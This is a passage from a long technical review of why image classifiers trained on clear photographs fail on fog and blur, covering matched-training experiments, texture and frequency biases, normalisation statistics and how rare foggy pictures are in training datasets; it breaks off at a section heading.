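There seems to be no equivalent of Real Blurry Images for fog, meaning a set of real foggy photographs with ImageNet labels on which many classifiers have been given the same test. The agreement found for blur can't be assumed to hold for fog, because ImageNet-C's blur programs at least roughly copy what a lens or a moving camera does, whereas its fog ignores distance, the variable that matters most in real fog. Wang and colleagues describe a better synthetic version, ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the shape of the scene to make fog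 thicken with distance and focus blur affect near and far objects differently. This corrects one known fault, but it is still unclear how closely the synthetic fog matches real fog.

A test by Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggests that gains on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones, although it concerns darkness and person detectors. They ran the YOLOv11 detector on 300 real night pictures taken from drones. It found 2 of 759 people, close to the zero it had scored at their darkest synthetic level. After they trained it further on artificially darkened pictures, its recall at that level rose from 0 to 19 percent, but it found only 4 people in the real night pictures. The real pictures also showed city streets instead of open country, and without daytime pictures of the same streets nobody can tell how much the darkness and the setting each contributed to the missed detections.

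Some driving datasets contain real fog along with clear views of matching scenes, which is part of what a proper fog test needs. Fauzan and Surya mention these datasets but did not use them. Plotting real fog on the same axis as their curves would also require, for each picture, a visibility reading from an instrument near the camera and the distance to the object.

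## Why does a network trained on clear pictures fail on degraded ones?

Haze and blur destroy some of the information in a picture, but a network can also fail because it never learned to use what is left. Researchers can separate the two causes with matched training, in which they train another copy of the network on pictures with the same type and severity of degradation as the test pictures. If the new copy is more accurate on the test pictures, missing information can't explain that part of the original network's failure.

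### Lost information and missing training

Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, made this comparison by adding synthetic haze to Caltech-256 images. Their densest haze has β = 5. If their unitless distance scale runs from 0 at the camera to 1 at the back of the scene, a surface a fifth of the way back keeps 37 percent of its contrast and one halfway back keeps 8 percent.

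AlexNet, trained on clear photographs, classified 71.7 percent of the clear test pictures correctly but only 21.7 percent of the hazy ones. Training it on pictures with matching haze raised its accuracy on the hazy ones to 51.9 percent, recovering about 30 of the 50 points lost to haze.

Pei and colleagues ran the same comparison with VGG-16 and with motion blur in their broader study of degradations. The table gives their results for the strongest haze and the longest blur they used.

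| Network | Degradation | Trained and tested on clear | Trained on clear, tested on degraded | Matched training | Points recovered | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Haze, β = 5 | 71.7% | 21.7% | 51.9% | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| VGG-16 | Haze, β = 5 | 81.0% | 33.0% | 67.8% | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | Motion blur, 40 pixels | 71.7% | 10.4% | 51.4% | 41.0 | 20.3 |
| VGG-16 | Motion blur, 40 pixels | 81.0% | 11.2% | 59.0% | 47.8 | 22.0 |

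Matched training recovered between 60 and 73 percent of the lost performance in every row. The lack of such training therefore explains most of the failure, at least for these two networks and these synthetic degradations.

It is tempting to read the last column as the information that haze and blur destroyed. To see why that is wrong, write B for the accuracy of the best possible classifier on a set of pictures, and S for how far a real network falls short of it. Then

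points left = (B_clear − B_hazy) + (S_hazy − S_clear)

The first bracket measures lost information, and the second measures how much worse the network's own weakness is in haze than in clear air. Nobody knows B for either set, but the table gives a minimum for the hazy one. VGG-16 named 67.8 percent of the pictures correctly in the same haze, so the pictures contained enough information for at least that score, and much of AlexNet's shortfall was due to the network itself.

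The training set was also small. Pei and colleagues had 60 training photographs per class and set aside 12 of them to monitor training. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so even the "matched" network learned its basic filters from mostly clear pictures. Training VGG-16 on all seven haze levels together gave it seven times as many pictures and raised its accuracy at β = 5 from 67.8 to 69.2 percent. Training on all the motion blur levels together raised accuracy at 40 pixels from 59.0 to 61.3 percent. The added pictures were the same photographs with different amounts of degradation, so these gains are weak evidence of what a very large hazy training set could do.

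The gap could also be larger than 20 points. A modern network would do better on both clear and hazy pictures, and the gap would widen if it improved more on the clear ones.

Other results in the broader study support the view that the network mostly lacks training. AlexNet trained on the densest haze scores 58.9 percent on clear pictures, compared with 52.1 percent in that haze. (The two studies differ by 0.2 points on the second figure.) A network trained on clear pictures does far worse when tested in haze. A network trained in haze seems to learn to use features that are also present in clear pictures, while one trained on clear pictures seems to depend on something that haze removes.

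Training on even light haze prepares a network well for dense haze. AlexNet trained at β = 1.5 reaches 40.3 percent accuracy at β = 5, which closes about three-fifths of the gap between training on clear images and training at β = 5. Training on blur helps less. With training on a 15-pixel motion blur, accuracy at 40 pixels is 22.8 percent, which closes only three-tenths of the corresponding gap. One likely reason is that a 15-pixel blur preserves patterns that a 40-pixel blur removes, so the network learns to rely on detail that is missing from the more blurred images. Pei and colleagues also turned the blur from 15 to 40 degrees as they lengthened it, so the change of direction may explain part of the difference.

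The same test on real haze used 4,610 hazy photographs from the internet in 20 classes and 3,000 clear ones in the same classes. VGG-16 trained on the clear photographs scored 98.0 percent on clear pictures and 62.3 percent on hazy ones. Training on real hazy photographs raised the score on hazy pictures to 81.2 percent, which recovered about half of the loss, less than with synthetic haze. But the hazy and clear sets show different scenes, and the hazy ones may simply contain smaller or more awkward objects.

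### Fine texture

A network trained on clear pictures could depend on many features that degradation removes. The best-known candidate is fine texture, such as fur or bark. Geirhos and colleagues argued for this in 2019 using pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture, mostly identified the object by texture, whereas people mostly went by outline. The same group then trained networks on pictures with randomised textures. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that these networks relied more on shape and handled corrupted pictures better.

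This explanation fits the blurred Persian cat that was labelled a toy poodle, but it is contested. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives it more weight than the outline. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have led them to favour shape.

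Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept 83 percent when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28 percent with a 6-by-6 grid. They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. On the 6-by-6 grid, people kept 76 percent and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent.

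Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the comparison is unfair, because shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing. To put both on one scale, they describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute how well the classes separate:

J = (scatter between classes) / (scatter within classes)

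damage = 1 − J_degraded / J_clear

In a further comparison, all five CNNs tested kept less accuracy under Gaussian blur than under a distortion that bends the picture, when both damaged the picture equally. This again suggests that the networks depend on texture.

The damage scale probably exaggerates how well the classes separated to begin with, because Jiang and colleagues fitted it, with up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 clear pictures that they then scored. It also reflects only what the hand-designed measurements capture. Both groups used the 16 broad classes of the older experiments. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that some of these, such as boat and car, have plain metal surfaces that carry little information, so they are poorly suited to testing reliance on texture.

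Gaussian blur degrades both texture and the edges of small parts, so a network that depends on either will suffer. The dispute over which of the two networks rely on therefore matters less for blur than it seems. In measurements by Burgert and colleagues, a blur of σ = 2 left 31 percent of the fine-pattern energy, and the blurred images scored 58 percent on how well their edges matched the original.

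### Fine and coarse patterns

Frequency is a cleaner way to divide up a picture than texture and shape. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it to explain why some kinds of training help with blur and harm accuracy in fog. For a clear picture X and its degraded version C(X), they calculated how much of the change is fine:

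share of fine change = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Many kinds of blur score high on this measure, but fog scores low.

Yin and colleagues found that fog mainly changes coarse patterns because they measured absolute change. This is consistent with the haze equation, in which coarse and fine patterns lose the same share of their contrast. The equation gives the change in brightness as I − J = (1 − t)·(A − J). Most of the brightness variation in a photograph is coarse, so most of this change is coarse too. The clouds that ImageNet-C adds to simulate fog are also coarse.

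Yin and colleagues then trained three versions of ResNet-50. The first learned from pictures with fine patterns removed, and the second from pictures put through a very mild filter for removing coarse ones. As they define it, the mild filter should remove little more than the average brightness and any exactly horizontal or vertical stripes. They tested these two versions on pictures filtered in the same way. The third learned from unfiltered pictures with random noise added, which discourages a network from relying on fine patterns. The results are averages over the five ImageNet-C severity levels.

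| Training of ResNet-50 | Clear | Fog | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine patterns removed | 70.8% | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| Average brightness removed | 75.0% | 64.6% | 44.1% |
| Random noise added | 74.3% | 47.4% | 52.9% |

A network that doesn't depend on fine patterns loses 13 points between clear and blurred pictures, compared with 26 for the ordinary network, as expected if dependence on these patterns causes the failure in blur. In fog, however, it loses 31 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network. Dependence on fine patterns therefore can't be the main reason for failure in this kind of fog.

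The results with filters are harder to interpret because the filters were also applied to the test pictures. A filter that removes fine patterns makes a clear and a blurred picture look more alike, regardless of what the network has learned. The version trained with noise was tested on unfiltered pictures, so it avoids this problem. Its accuracy rose by less than three points in defocus blur and fell by almost ten in fog. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training lowered accuracy in motion blur from 80.8 to 77.2 percent. The evidence that a shift towards coarse patterns harms accuracy in fog is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps with blur.

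Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, tried a different intervention for blur. They left the training pictures as they were and added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring responses in the network's first layer:

penalty = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

The penalty discourages filters that react erratically to fine detail. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reduced errors on blur and noise but increased them on fog. The error on clear pictures rose from 11.8 to 14.8 percent, so the fine detail had been useful. Since the network saw no additional blurred pictures and nobody filtered the test pictures, the improvement on blur is the best evidence here that reliance on fine detail causes part of the failure on blurred pictures.

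If fog harms a network by changing coarse patterns, training on random coarse noise should make the network more robust to fog. Yin and colleagues also tested this prediction by training a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but the network did not become more robust.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
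| Training with fog-like noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The network became more robust to coarse noise but much worse in fog. Yin and colleagues suspect that so much of a photograph's content is in coarse patterns that a network can't ignore them. Saikia and colleagues later found that another coarse change, varying the contrast of the training pictures, reduced errors in fog without increasing them on clear pictures, though errors in blur rose. Lower contrast keeps the coarse patterns but makes them fainter, as real fog does, whereas random noise replaces them with unrelated ones. So the frequency of a degradation doesn't determine what a network has to learn about it.

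### Low-frequency shortcuts

A network may also depend too heavily on the coarsest patterns of all, such as the overall brightness and colour of the picture. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, looked for this in tasks where the class lies in a surface and there is often no object to outline. Their main tasks were:

- tissue samples under the microscope, in 14 classes
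- fabrics, in 27 classes
- ground terrain such as leaves and grass, in 40 classes
- real and AI-generated pictures, in 2 classes

They added galaxies and satellite images as mixed cases, and CIFAR-10 for comparison.

Şirin and colleagues wrote each picture as a sum of cosine patterns, from coarse to fine, and grouped patterns of similar fineness into components. The lowest component is the average of each colour over the whole picture. They removed one component at a time from the test pictures and recorded how much accuracy fell. In a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the lowest component alone contributed 28 percent for terrain and 24 percent for tissue. Shrinking the pictures to 56 pixels across raised these figures to 47 and 35 percent.

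The network relied on average colour, an easy clue, and neglected better ones. Researchers call this a shortcut. Retraining with the lowest component removed from both the training and test pictures raised mean accuracy on the terrain pictures, over six training settings, from 69.0 to 76.0 percent. Across the surface tasks, the gain on clear pictures was up to 10 percent.

A network with this habit should fail badly in fog, which changes the average colour, but lose little accuracy under blur, which does not. Şirin and colleagues tested both at ImageNet-C severity 1. On the surface tasks, accuracy dropped by as much as 70 percent in fog but stayed close to its clear-picture value under Gaussian blur. On CIFAR-10, where the network used a wider range of components, light fog reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Yin and colleagues had found the same in 2019, with accuracy of 96.3 percent on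 clear CIFAR-10 pictures and 96.1 percent at fog severity 1.

Removing the coarsest components raised accuracy in fog by up to 40 percent, though it remained well below the level on clear pictures. Fog also weakens fine patterns, which the retrained network depends on more. For the same reason, accuracy under blur rose in some cases and fell in others. Results were similar at severities 2 and 3.

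The removal did not help every network.

| Network and task | Effect of removing the coarsest components |
|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, fabrics | Accuracy on clear pictures falls |
| ResNet-50, galaxies and satellite images | About 1% lower on clear pictures, up to 3–7% higher on degraded ones |
| DINOv2, terrain | Up to 1.5% higher on clear pictures, 4% on degraded ones |
| DINOv3, terrain | Steady at first, then falls |
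| CLIP, terrain | Falls sharply |
| Hibou-L, tissue | Steady at first, then falls |
| CONCH, tissue | Falls sharply |

Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and relate them by self-attention. Hibou-L and CONCH are large networks pretrained on tissue images, and CONCH, like CLIP, was trained on captioned pictures. Şirin and colleagues suggest that training a network to match pictures to broad descriptions encourages it to rely on coarse clues. But they trained only a final layer on top of the frozen networks, so CLIP could not learn other clues. Its sharp fall in performance may show only that it had not been trained on tissue images.

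Removing the coarsest components changes what the network learns, but it also deletes much of the fog from the test picture. Either effect could explain the higher accuracy in fog, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The gain on clear pictures is better evidence for a shortcut, since those contain no fog to delete.

The two frequency studies agree on the direction of the effects. In both, removing the coarsest information from ResNet-50's pictures improved accuracy in fog, by seven points on ImageNet. However, Yin and colleagues found ordinary networks sensitive to changes at nearly every frequency except the very lowest, while the networks of Şirin and colleagues were most fragile at the lowest frequencies. This is probably because the tasks differ, since average colour is a good guide to a type of soil but not to a breed of dog. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity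 and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

Şirin and colleagues found signs of the shortcut in ordinary photographs of objects. They trained ResNet-50 on 60 classes photographed in four kinds of setting and tested it in a new one, such as among rocks. Removing the coarsest components raised accuracy by up to 8 percent. However, that test changed the background, and nobody has shown that the same shortcut causes a large share of the accuracy loss when an object classifier is used on foggy images.

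### Normalisation statistics

The explanations so far concern which clues a network uses. A network can also have the right filters and still fail because their responses come out at the wrong strength. Many CNNs, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales the response x of each filter:

y = g·(x − m)/s + b

The numbers m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses, and g and b are learned. During training, the network computes m and s from the current batch of pictures and keeps running averages of both. After training, it uses the stored averages, which describe clear pictures if the training pictures were clear.

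Suppose a veil with the same transmission t covers the whole picture. The response of a first-layer filter changes from x to t·x + c, where c is the brightness of the veil, A·(1 − t), times the sum of the filter's weights. For an edge filter the weights add up to zero, so c = 0 and the response shrinks to t·x.

When visibility is 62.5 m, the fraction of contrast left at 13.8 m is t = 0.42. If the responses follow a bell curve and the next step passes on only those more than one standard deviation above the mean, 16 percent get through in a clear picture. In the fog, the same threshold is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.9 percent get through. The next layer then applies its own stored averages to an input far weaker than any in training, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

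For this simple kind of fog, the cure is exact in the first layer. With m and s computed afresh from foggy pictures, the new mean is t·m + c and the new standard deviation is t·s, so

(t·x + c − (t·m + c)) / (t·s) = (x − m)/s

and the fog cancels out, apart from noise and rounding. Real fog thickens with distance, so the cancellation would be only partial. Blur has no single factor to cancel. It weakens filters for fine detail a great deal and filters for coarse patterns hardly at all, and rescaling a weak response can't bring back detail that is gone. If mismatched statistics were the main problem, new ones should therefore help more in fog than in blur.

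Saikia and colleagues recomputed m and s from unlabelled degraded pictures and left the learned weights unchanged. ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2. On objects cut out of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, its average error fell from 23.5 to 16.8 percent. Changing only these stored numbers removed more than a quarter of the errors in real bad weather, so the mismatch clearly matters. However, they report only averages over many degradations, without separate figures for fog and blur, so the prediction that fog should benefit more remains untested.

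Mismatched batch statistics can't explain the Caltech-256 results, because AlexNet and the original VGG-16 have no batch normalisation. A similar mismatch can still occur in these networks, since their later layers also learned from responses of a certain strength. Pei and colleagues displayed VGG-16's internal responses to a few degraded pictures and found that the early layers responded less distinctly than they did to clear pictures. The network mistook a motion-blurred butterfly for a mushroom. A few pictures judged by eye aren't enough to determine whether the early responses were too weak or the detail was missing.

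Matched training adjusts the filters and all the later layers at once, so the 30 points that AlexNet regained in haze may come from less reliance on fine texture, less reliance on overall brightness, or later layers that adapted to weaker responses. Retraining one part of the network at a time would help to separate these causes, but Pei and colleagues did not try it.

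## How rare are degraded pictures in training sets?

Matched training recovered most of the accuracy that Pei and colleagues' networks lost to haze and blur, so it matters how many hazy or blurred pictures an ordinary training set contains. The degraded share, p, is the fraction of training pictures that show a given degradation. How to interpret a test score depends on whether p is zero, tiny or large.

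If a condition is absent from the training set (p = 0), a test measures how well the network recognises objects under a condition that is new to it. The tester has to be sure that the condition is absent, which is why ImageNet-C has a rule about training images.

If a condition is rare, the test should show how much the network learned from a handful of examples. An ordinary test set can't show this, because it is as short of the condition as the training set. The accuracy q measured on n pictures has a standard error of

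√(q·(1 − q)/n)

To measure an accuracy of 50 percent on foggy pictures to within 3 points either way, with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 1,070 foggy pictures. In a collection where 0.13 percent of the pictures show fog, finding that many would take more than 800,000 pictures, so testers have to collect foggy ones deliberately.

If a condition is common, an ordinary test set already contains many pictures of it, and the tester need only score them separately. Any remaining loss of accuracy is then unlikely to come from a shortage of such pictures in training.

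The same collection can fall under all three headings, since it may have many pictures of light mist, a few of fog and none of dense fog.

### The counts that exist

The best counts come from driving datasets. BDD100K contains 100,000 driving videos from American cities, including foggy San Francisco. Its makers tagged pictures by weather, type of scene and time of day, but *BDD100K* (2018) presents the weather figures only in a chart, so exact numbers come from people who later sorted the pictures by tag. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports 13 foggy pictures among the 10,000 in the validation set. That was too few for a meaningful score, so the paper's tests on BDD100K cover real rain and snow but not real fog.

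Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, turned BDD100K into a classification set by cutting out single objects in seven classes. Of the 25,248 training cutouts, 36 are tagged as foggy. The test set has six foggy cutouts, so one mistake would change the accuracy in fog by 17 percentage points. For their fog tests, they instead added artificial fog to the test pictures.

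These figures depend on tags that are sometimes wrong. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows BDD100K pictures tagged "rainy" in which the weather is clear or cloudy. Another 3,295 of the training cutouts have "undefined" weather, and if one in ninety of those showed fog, the count of 36 would double. The count could also overstate the variety, because one foggy photograph can supply several cutouts.

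Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 25,000 street scenes, was designed to include bad weather and night, but Dai and colleagues looked through it by hand and found only around 10 foggy pictures. They found rather more with mist, in which visibility is at least a kilometre.

| Collection | Pictures | Foggy | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, validation set | 10,000 | 13 | 0.13% | Weather tags |
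| Cutouts from BDD100K, training set | 25,248 | 36 | 0.14% | Weather tags |
| Mapillary Vistas | 25,000 | about 10 | 0.04% | Inspection by eye |
| ImageNet, training set | 1.2 million | no known count | – | – |
| LAION-400M (pictures from the web) | about 400 million | no known count | – | – |

Nobody seems to have published a count of the degraded pictures in ImageNet. Some of its photographs surely have a blurred background or a misty horizon, though researchers usually assume it contains no blur or fog. When the makers of a commercial vision-language model keep its training pictures private, outsiders can't count the degraded ones.

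None of these collections seems to have a count of blurred pictures. BDD100K's tags do not cover blur, which is harder to define than fog because a photograph can be sharp in one place and blurred in another, and scaling it down reduces the blur.

A program could do the counting if it had a reliable measure. *STEREOFOG* (2023), which presents 10,067 pairs of clear and foggy pictures from a university campus in Utah, grades the fog by the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian at a pixel is the sum of its four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself, so it is large at edges and zero on a plain surface. Under a uniform veil, the haze equation multiplies every such difference by the transmission t, and therefore

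variance in fog = t² · variance in clear air

With 42 percent of the contrast left, the variance drops to 18 percent of its clear value. Blur also lowers the variance, and a clear photograph of a plain wall has low variance to begin with. The measure works reasonably well for comparing two pictures of the same scene, as in *STEREOFOG*, but in a mixed collection a low value could indicate fog, blur or a plain wall.

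### Why there are so few

Fog is uncommon, and people take fewer pictures in bad weather. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) lists only a few driving datasets that contain real fog. One of them, DrivingStereo, has four foggy sequences.

Cameras often produce blurred photographs, but people delete them and upload the sharp ones. This is probably the main reason blur is scarce in collections gathered from photo websites, though nobody appears to have measured the size of the effect. Dashboard cameras record continuously, so driving videos should contain more motion blur than photo albums do.

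The makers of a data set then filter it, often for good reasons. Diet and colleagues discarded objects less than 30 pixels wide because enlarging them to the standard size blurred them. They also checked the remaining cutouts by hand and removed faulty ones. Dai and colleagues wanted foggy pictures, but they put their camera behind the windscreen because dew settled on the lens within moments outside the car and blurred everything. Their pictures therefore show fog without the effects of a wet lens.

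The last obstacle is labelling, which Dai and colleagues describe as very difficult to do precisely in dense fog. They asked annotators for the class of every pixel. Where fog made the class uncertain, the annotators marked the pixel "void", which removes it from the score. Objects that annotators can't make out get no label, which biases the labelled objects towards those that fog has hidden least.

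### Collections made to fill the gap

Several groups have deliberately collected pictures of fog. The oldest set in the table below is Foggy Driving, introduced in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017). It has 101 pictures, 51 taken with a mobile phone around Zurich and 50 found on the web. All of them are labelled, but only 33 have fine labels.

Foggy Zurich came later and has 3,808 pictures, which Dai and colleagues took from four long drives at one frame per second, so it covers roughly an hour of driving. They ranked the frames by estimated fog density and picked 40 varied scenes with dense fog to label.

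| Collection | Foggy pictures | Labels for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving | 101 real | All, 33 of them fine |
| Foggy Zurich | 3,808 real | 40 pictures |
| ACDC | 1,000 real | Yes |
| RTTS | 3,026 real | Yes |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 20,550 synthetic | Taken over from the clear pictures |
| FogDrive | 132,996 simulated frames, each in three foggy versions | Supplied with the simulation |

The count for ACDC comes from *SUSTechGAN* (2024), which also lists about 1,000 pictures each for night, rain and snow. Fog is therefore common in ACDC, making up a quarter of the set. However, the labels are incomplete for object detection. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) describes how boxes for traffic lights and signs had to be derived from the pixel labels.

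The four real sets in the table have 4,167 labelled pictures in total. *FogGuard* (Gharatappeh, Neshatfar and colleagues, 2024) compares RTTS with two collections of mostly clear pictures used to train detectors: PASCAL VOC, which has 16,552, and COCO, which has about 116,000. Together, the four real sets are less than 4 percent the size of COCO. Researchers have also used some of these foggy pictures, such as those in Foggy Driving, only for testing.

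Synthetic fog removes the shortage of pictures. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) explains that Foggy Cityscapes was created because real foggy pictures are hard to collect and label. *FogDrive* (2026) simulates the streets as well as the weather. These sets are large because a program can turn one scene into several foggy versions. FogDrive's 132,996 frames come from 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, in six simulated towns.

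Large sets of real fog pictures exist too, but for detecting weather rather than objects. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) presents 503,875 pictures with nearly even numbers of each weather type, including fog, fog with rain and fog with snow. Three people labelled every picture, but the labels describe the weather, the sky and the road surface, so a network can't learn from them what a bus looks like in fog. The pictures also come from only 227 videos, about 2,200 from each, and neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical.

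### LAION-C and web-scale training data

The collections above were assembled by hand, but many recent networks learned from LAION, a family of data sets containing hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures with captions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such networks have already seen blur, bad weather and compression faults. If so, ImageNet-C's corruptions would no longer be out-of-distribution for them, and a good score on it, which people had taken as a sign of robustness, would instead show familiarity with its corruptions.

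As a replacement, they made six deliberately artificial distortions, which they also named LAION-C. One rebuilds the photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and another changes its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They give three kinds of evidence that the six distortions are further from LAION than those in ImageNet-C are.

An initial search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas easily found similar pictures. The share of such pictures, p, is therefore above zero. The search can't establish whether p is one in ten or one in a million, because a search engine returns only the pictures that match.

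For an earlier weather set, described in *Weather Classification*, Villarreal Guerra, Khanam and colleagues (2018) collected 1,100 foggy pictures from three photo websites. They called the task relatively easy, but to find that many they had to search for synonyms for fog, words in other languages and the names of towns known for it. The set also has 1,100 pictures each of rain and snow, but these equal numbers reflect its design, not how common each kind of picture is on the web. Counting search results wouldn't have shown this either, because many of the "rainy" results showed drops on a window or things to do indoors.

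But even a tiny share of LAION is a lot of pictures. If 0.01 percent of LAION-400M showed fog, that would be 40,000 photographs, ten times as many as in Foggy Zurich.

Li and colleagues also cite test scores as evidence. Their models' scores level off near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, but still vary widely on LAION-C. The team accepts that a near-perfect score could mean either that the network generalises very well or that the test isn't truly out-of-distribution.

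The difference in difficulty between the tests also comes partly from their design. Li and colleagues tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer fell to chance. ImageNet-C's distortions were not tuned this way, and its strongest fog is well below the level at which Fauzan and Surya's models failed. Harder settings make a test look less familiar, whatever images the network has seen.

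In Li and colleagues' own results, a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION scored 88.2 percent on the brightness checkerboard, compared with 99.8 percent on clear pictures, before any training on LAION-C's distortions. If such checkerboards are almost absent from the web, as Li and colleagues intend, a network can do well on a distortion that hardly ever appeared in its training data. A high score on blur therefore can't prove that the training data contained many blurred pictures.

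Scale is one possible explanation for the rest. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that can look for any object named in words. It measured robustness as the fraction of its clear-picture score that a detector keeps on degraded pictures. For motion blur on COCO, larger models tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between robustness and the number of training pictures was weaker, at 0.42.

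This weakens the argument from scores but doesn't refute it. Only the total number of training pictures is known, because nobody counted the blurred ones. The larger detectors were also mostly transformers and the less robust ones mostly CNNs, so the difference in robustness may come from architecture rather than model size. Pathak and colleagues found that networks with similar image-processing parts were similarly robust. These results are also for detectors, and classifiers may behave differently.

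The remaining evidence is a distance between whole collections. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) then compares the mean m and the covariance C of those features in two collections:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2·(C₁·C₂)^½)

Li and colleagues found a distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. Both test sets start from ImageNet photographs, so the difference is fair evidence that LAION-C's distorted images are less like the images in LAION than ImageNet-C's are.

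It is poor evidence about how common the old ones are. Suppose a web collection consists of clear pictures plus a share p of foggy ones, whose features match those of a foggy test set. The collection's mean lies a fraction p of the way from clear to foggy, so the first term of its distance from the foggy test set is

(1 − p)² · ‖m_fog − m_clear‖²

Raising p from zero to one in a thousand lowers this term by 0.2 percent, far too little to notice in figures as round as 40 and 70. The distance also averages over all of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so it can't separate blur, which may well be common on the web, from fog, which may not be. The features came from a CLIP network, and if CLIP has learned to give blurred and clear pictures similar features, the distance will be small no matter how few blurred pictures LAION contains.

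Li and colleagues make a strong case that web-scale data contain some blurred and foggy pictures, and that LAION-C is the better test of unfamiliar conditions. But whether blur and fog are no longer out-of-distribution also depends on how common such pictures are, which would be easy to estimate. People could mark the foggy and blurred pictures in a random sample of 10,000 from LAION. If one picture in a thousand were foggy or blurred, they would find about ten. If they found none, the share would be below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

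### Uneven spread over classes

Even a reliable figure for the overall share of foggy pictures can mislead, because a classifier has to recognise each class in fog, and the foggy pictures may all show other classes. Diet and colleagues' counts do not show how their 36 foggy cutouts are divided among seven classes. If fog were equally likely for every class, the 1,200 bikes would include 1.7 foggy ones on average, with a one in six chance of none. Rarer classes would almost certainly have no foggy examples. The tracking videos in BDD100K follow 131,000 objects, of which 34 are trains, and at the same rate of fog the expected number of foggy trains is 0.05.

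Real fog appears more often in pictures of some classes than others, because it gathers over water and in valleys and people photograph it when it makes a good picture. A hypothetical but plausible training set might have the dimensions of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,200 pictures each, and show fog in 0.1 percent of all pictures. Half of those foggy pictures might belong to just ten classes, such as ships, lighthouses and suspension bridges.

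| Classes | Foggy pictures per class | Share within the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ten outdoor classes | 60 | 5% |
| The other 990 | 0.6 on average | 0.05% |

If the remaining 600 pictures are distributed among the classes by chance alone, about 540 classes have no foggy pictures. The overall figure of 0.1 percent is then too low for ships, where fog is fairly common, and too high for more than half of the classes, where it is absent.

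Such a network may also learn to associate fog with particular classes. The ten outdoor classes make up 1 percent of the training set but half of its foggy pictures, so fog is strong evidence that a picture belongs to one of them, such as ship or lighthouse. Using this association lowers the training error, but it would also make the network more likely to classify a foggy lorry as a ship. A test on foggy ships would not detect that mistake.

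The fog collections have gaps of the same kind. The 40 labelled pictures of Foggy Zurich contain 27 people, or 0.7 per picture, compared with 7.0 in Cityscapes, a set of clear city streets. Dai and colleagues put this down to dense fog keeping traffic off the roads. That can't be the whole reason, because KITTI, another driving set with mostly clear weather, has only 0.8 people per picture, so the choice of streets matters as well. Twenty-seven people are very few to learn from or to test on. Dai and colleagues include cars and buildings, but not pedestrians or cyclists, in their list of classes with plenty of examples in dense fog.

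## How does accuracy depend on the share of degraded training pictures?

Training adjusts a network to lower its average loss over the training pictures. The loss on one picture is usually −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the right class. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. If a share p of the training pictures is degraded, the average splits in two:

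R = (1 − p)·R_clear + p·R_degraded

R_clear is the average loss on the clear pictures, and R_degraded is the average loss on the degraded ones. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write the same kind of sum for any groups in a data set, such as patients of different ages. When p, the share of degraded training pictures, is small, it can harm accuracy on degraded pictures in several ways, which are easy to confuse because lowering p tends to worsen them all at once.

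### What a small share does

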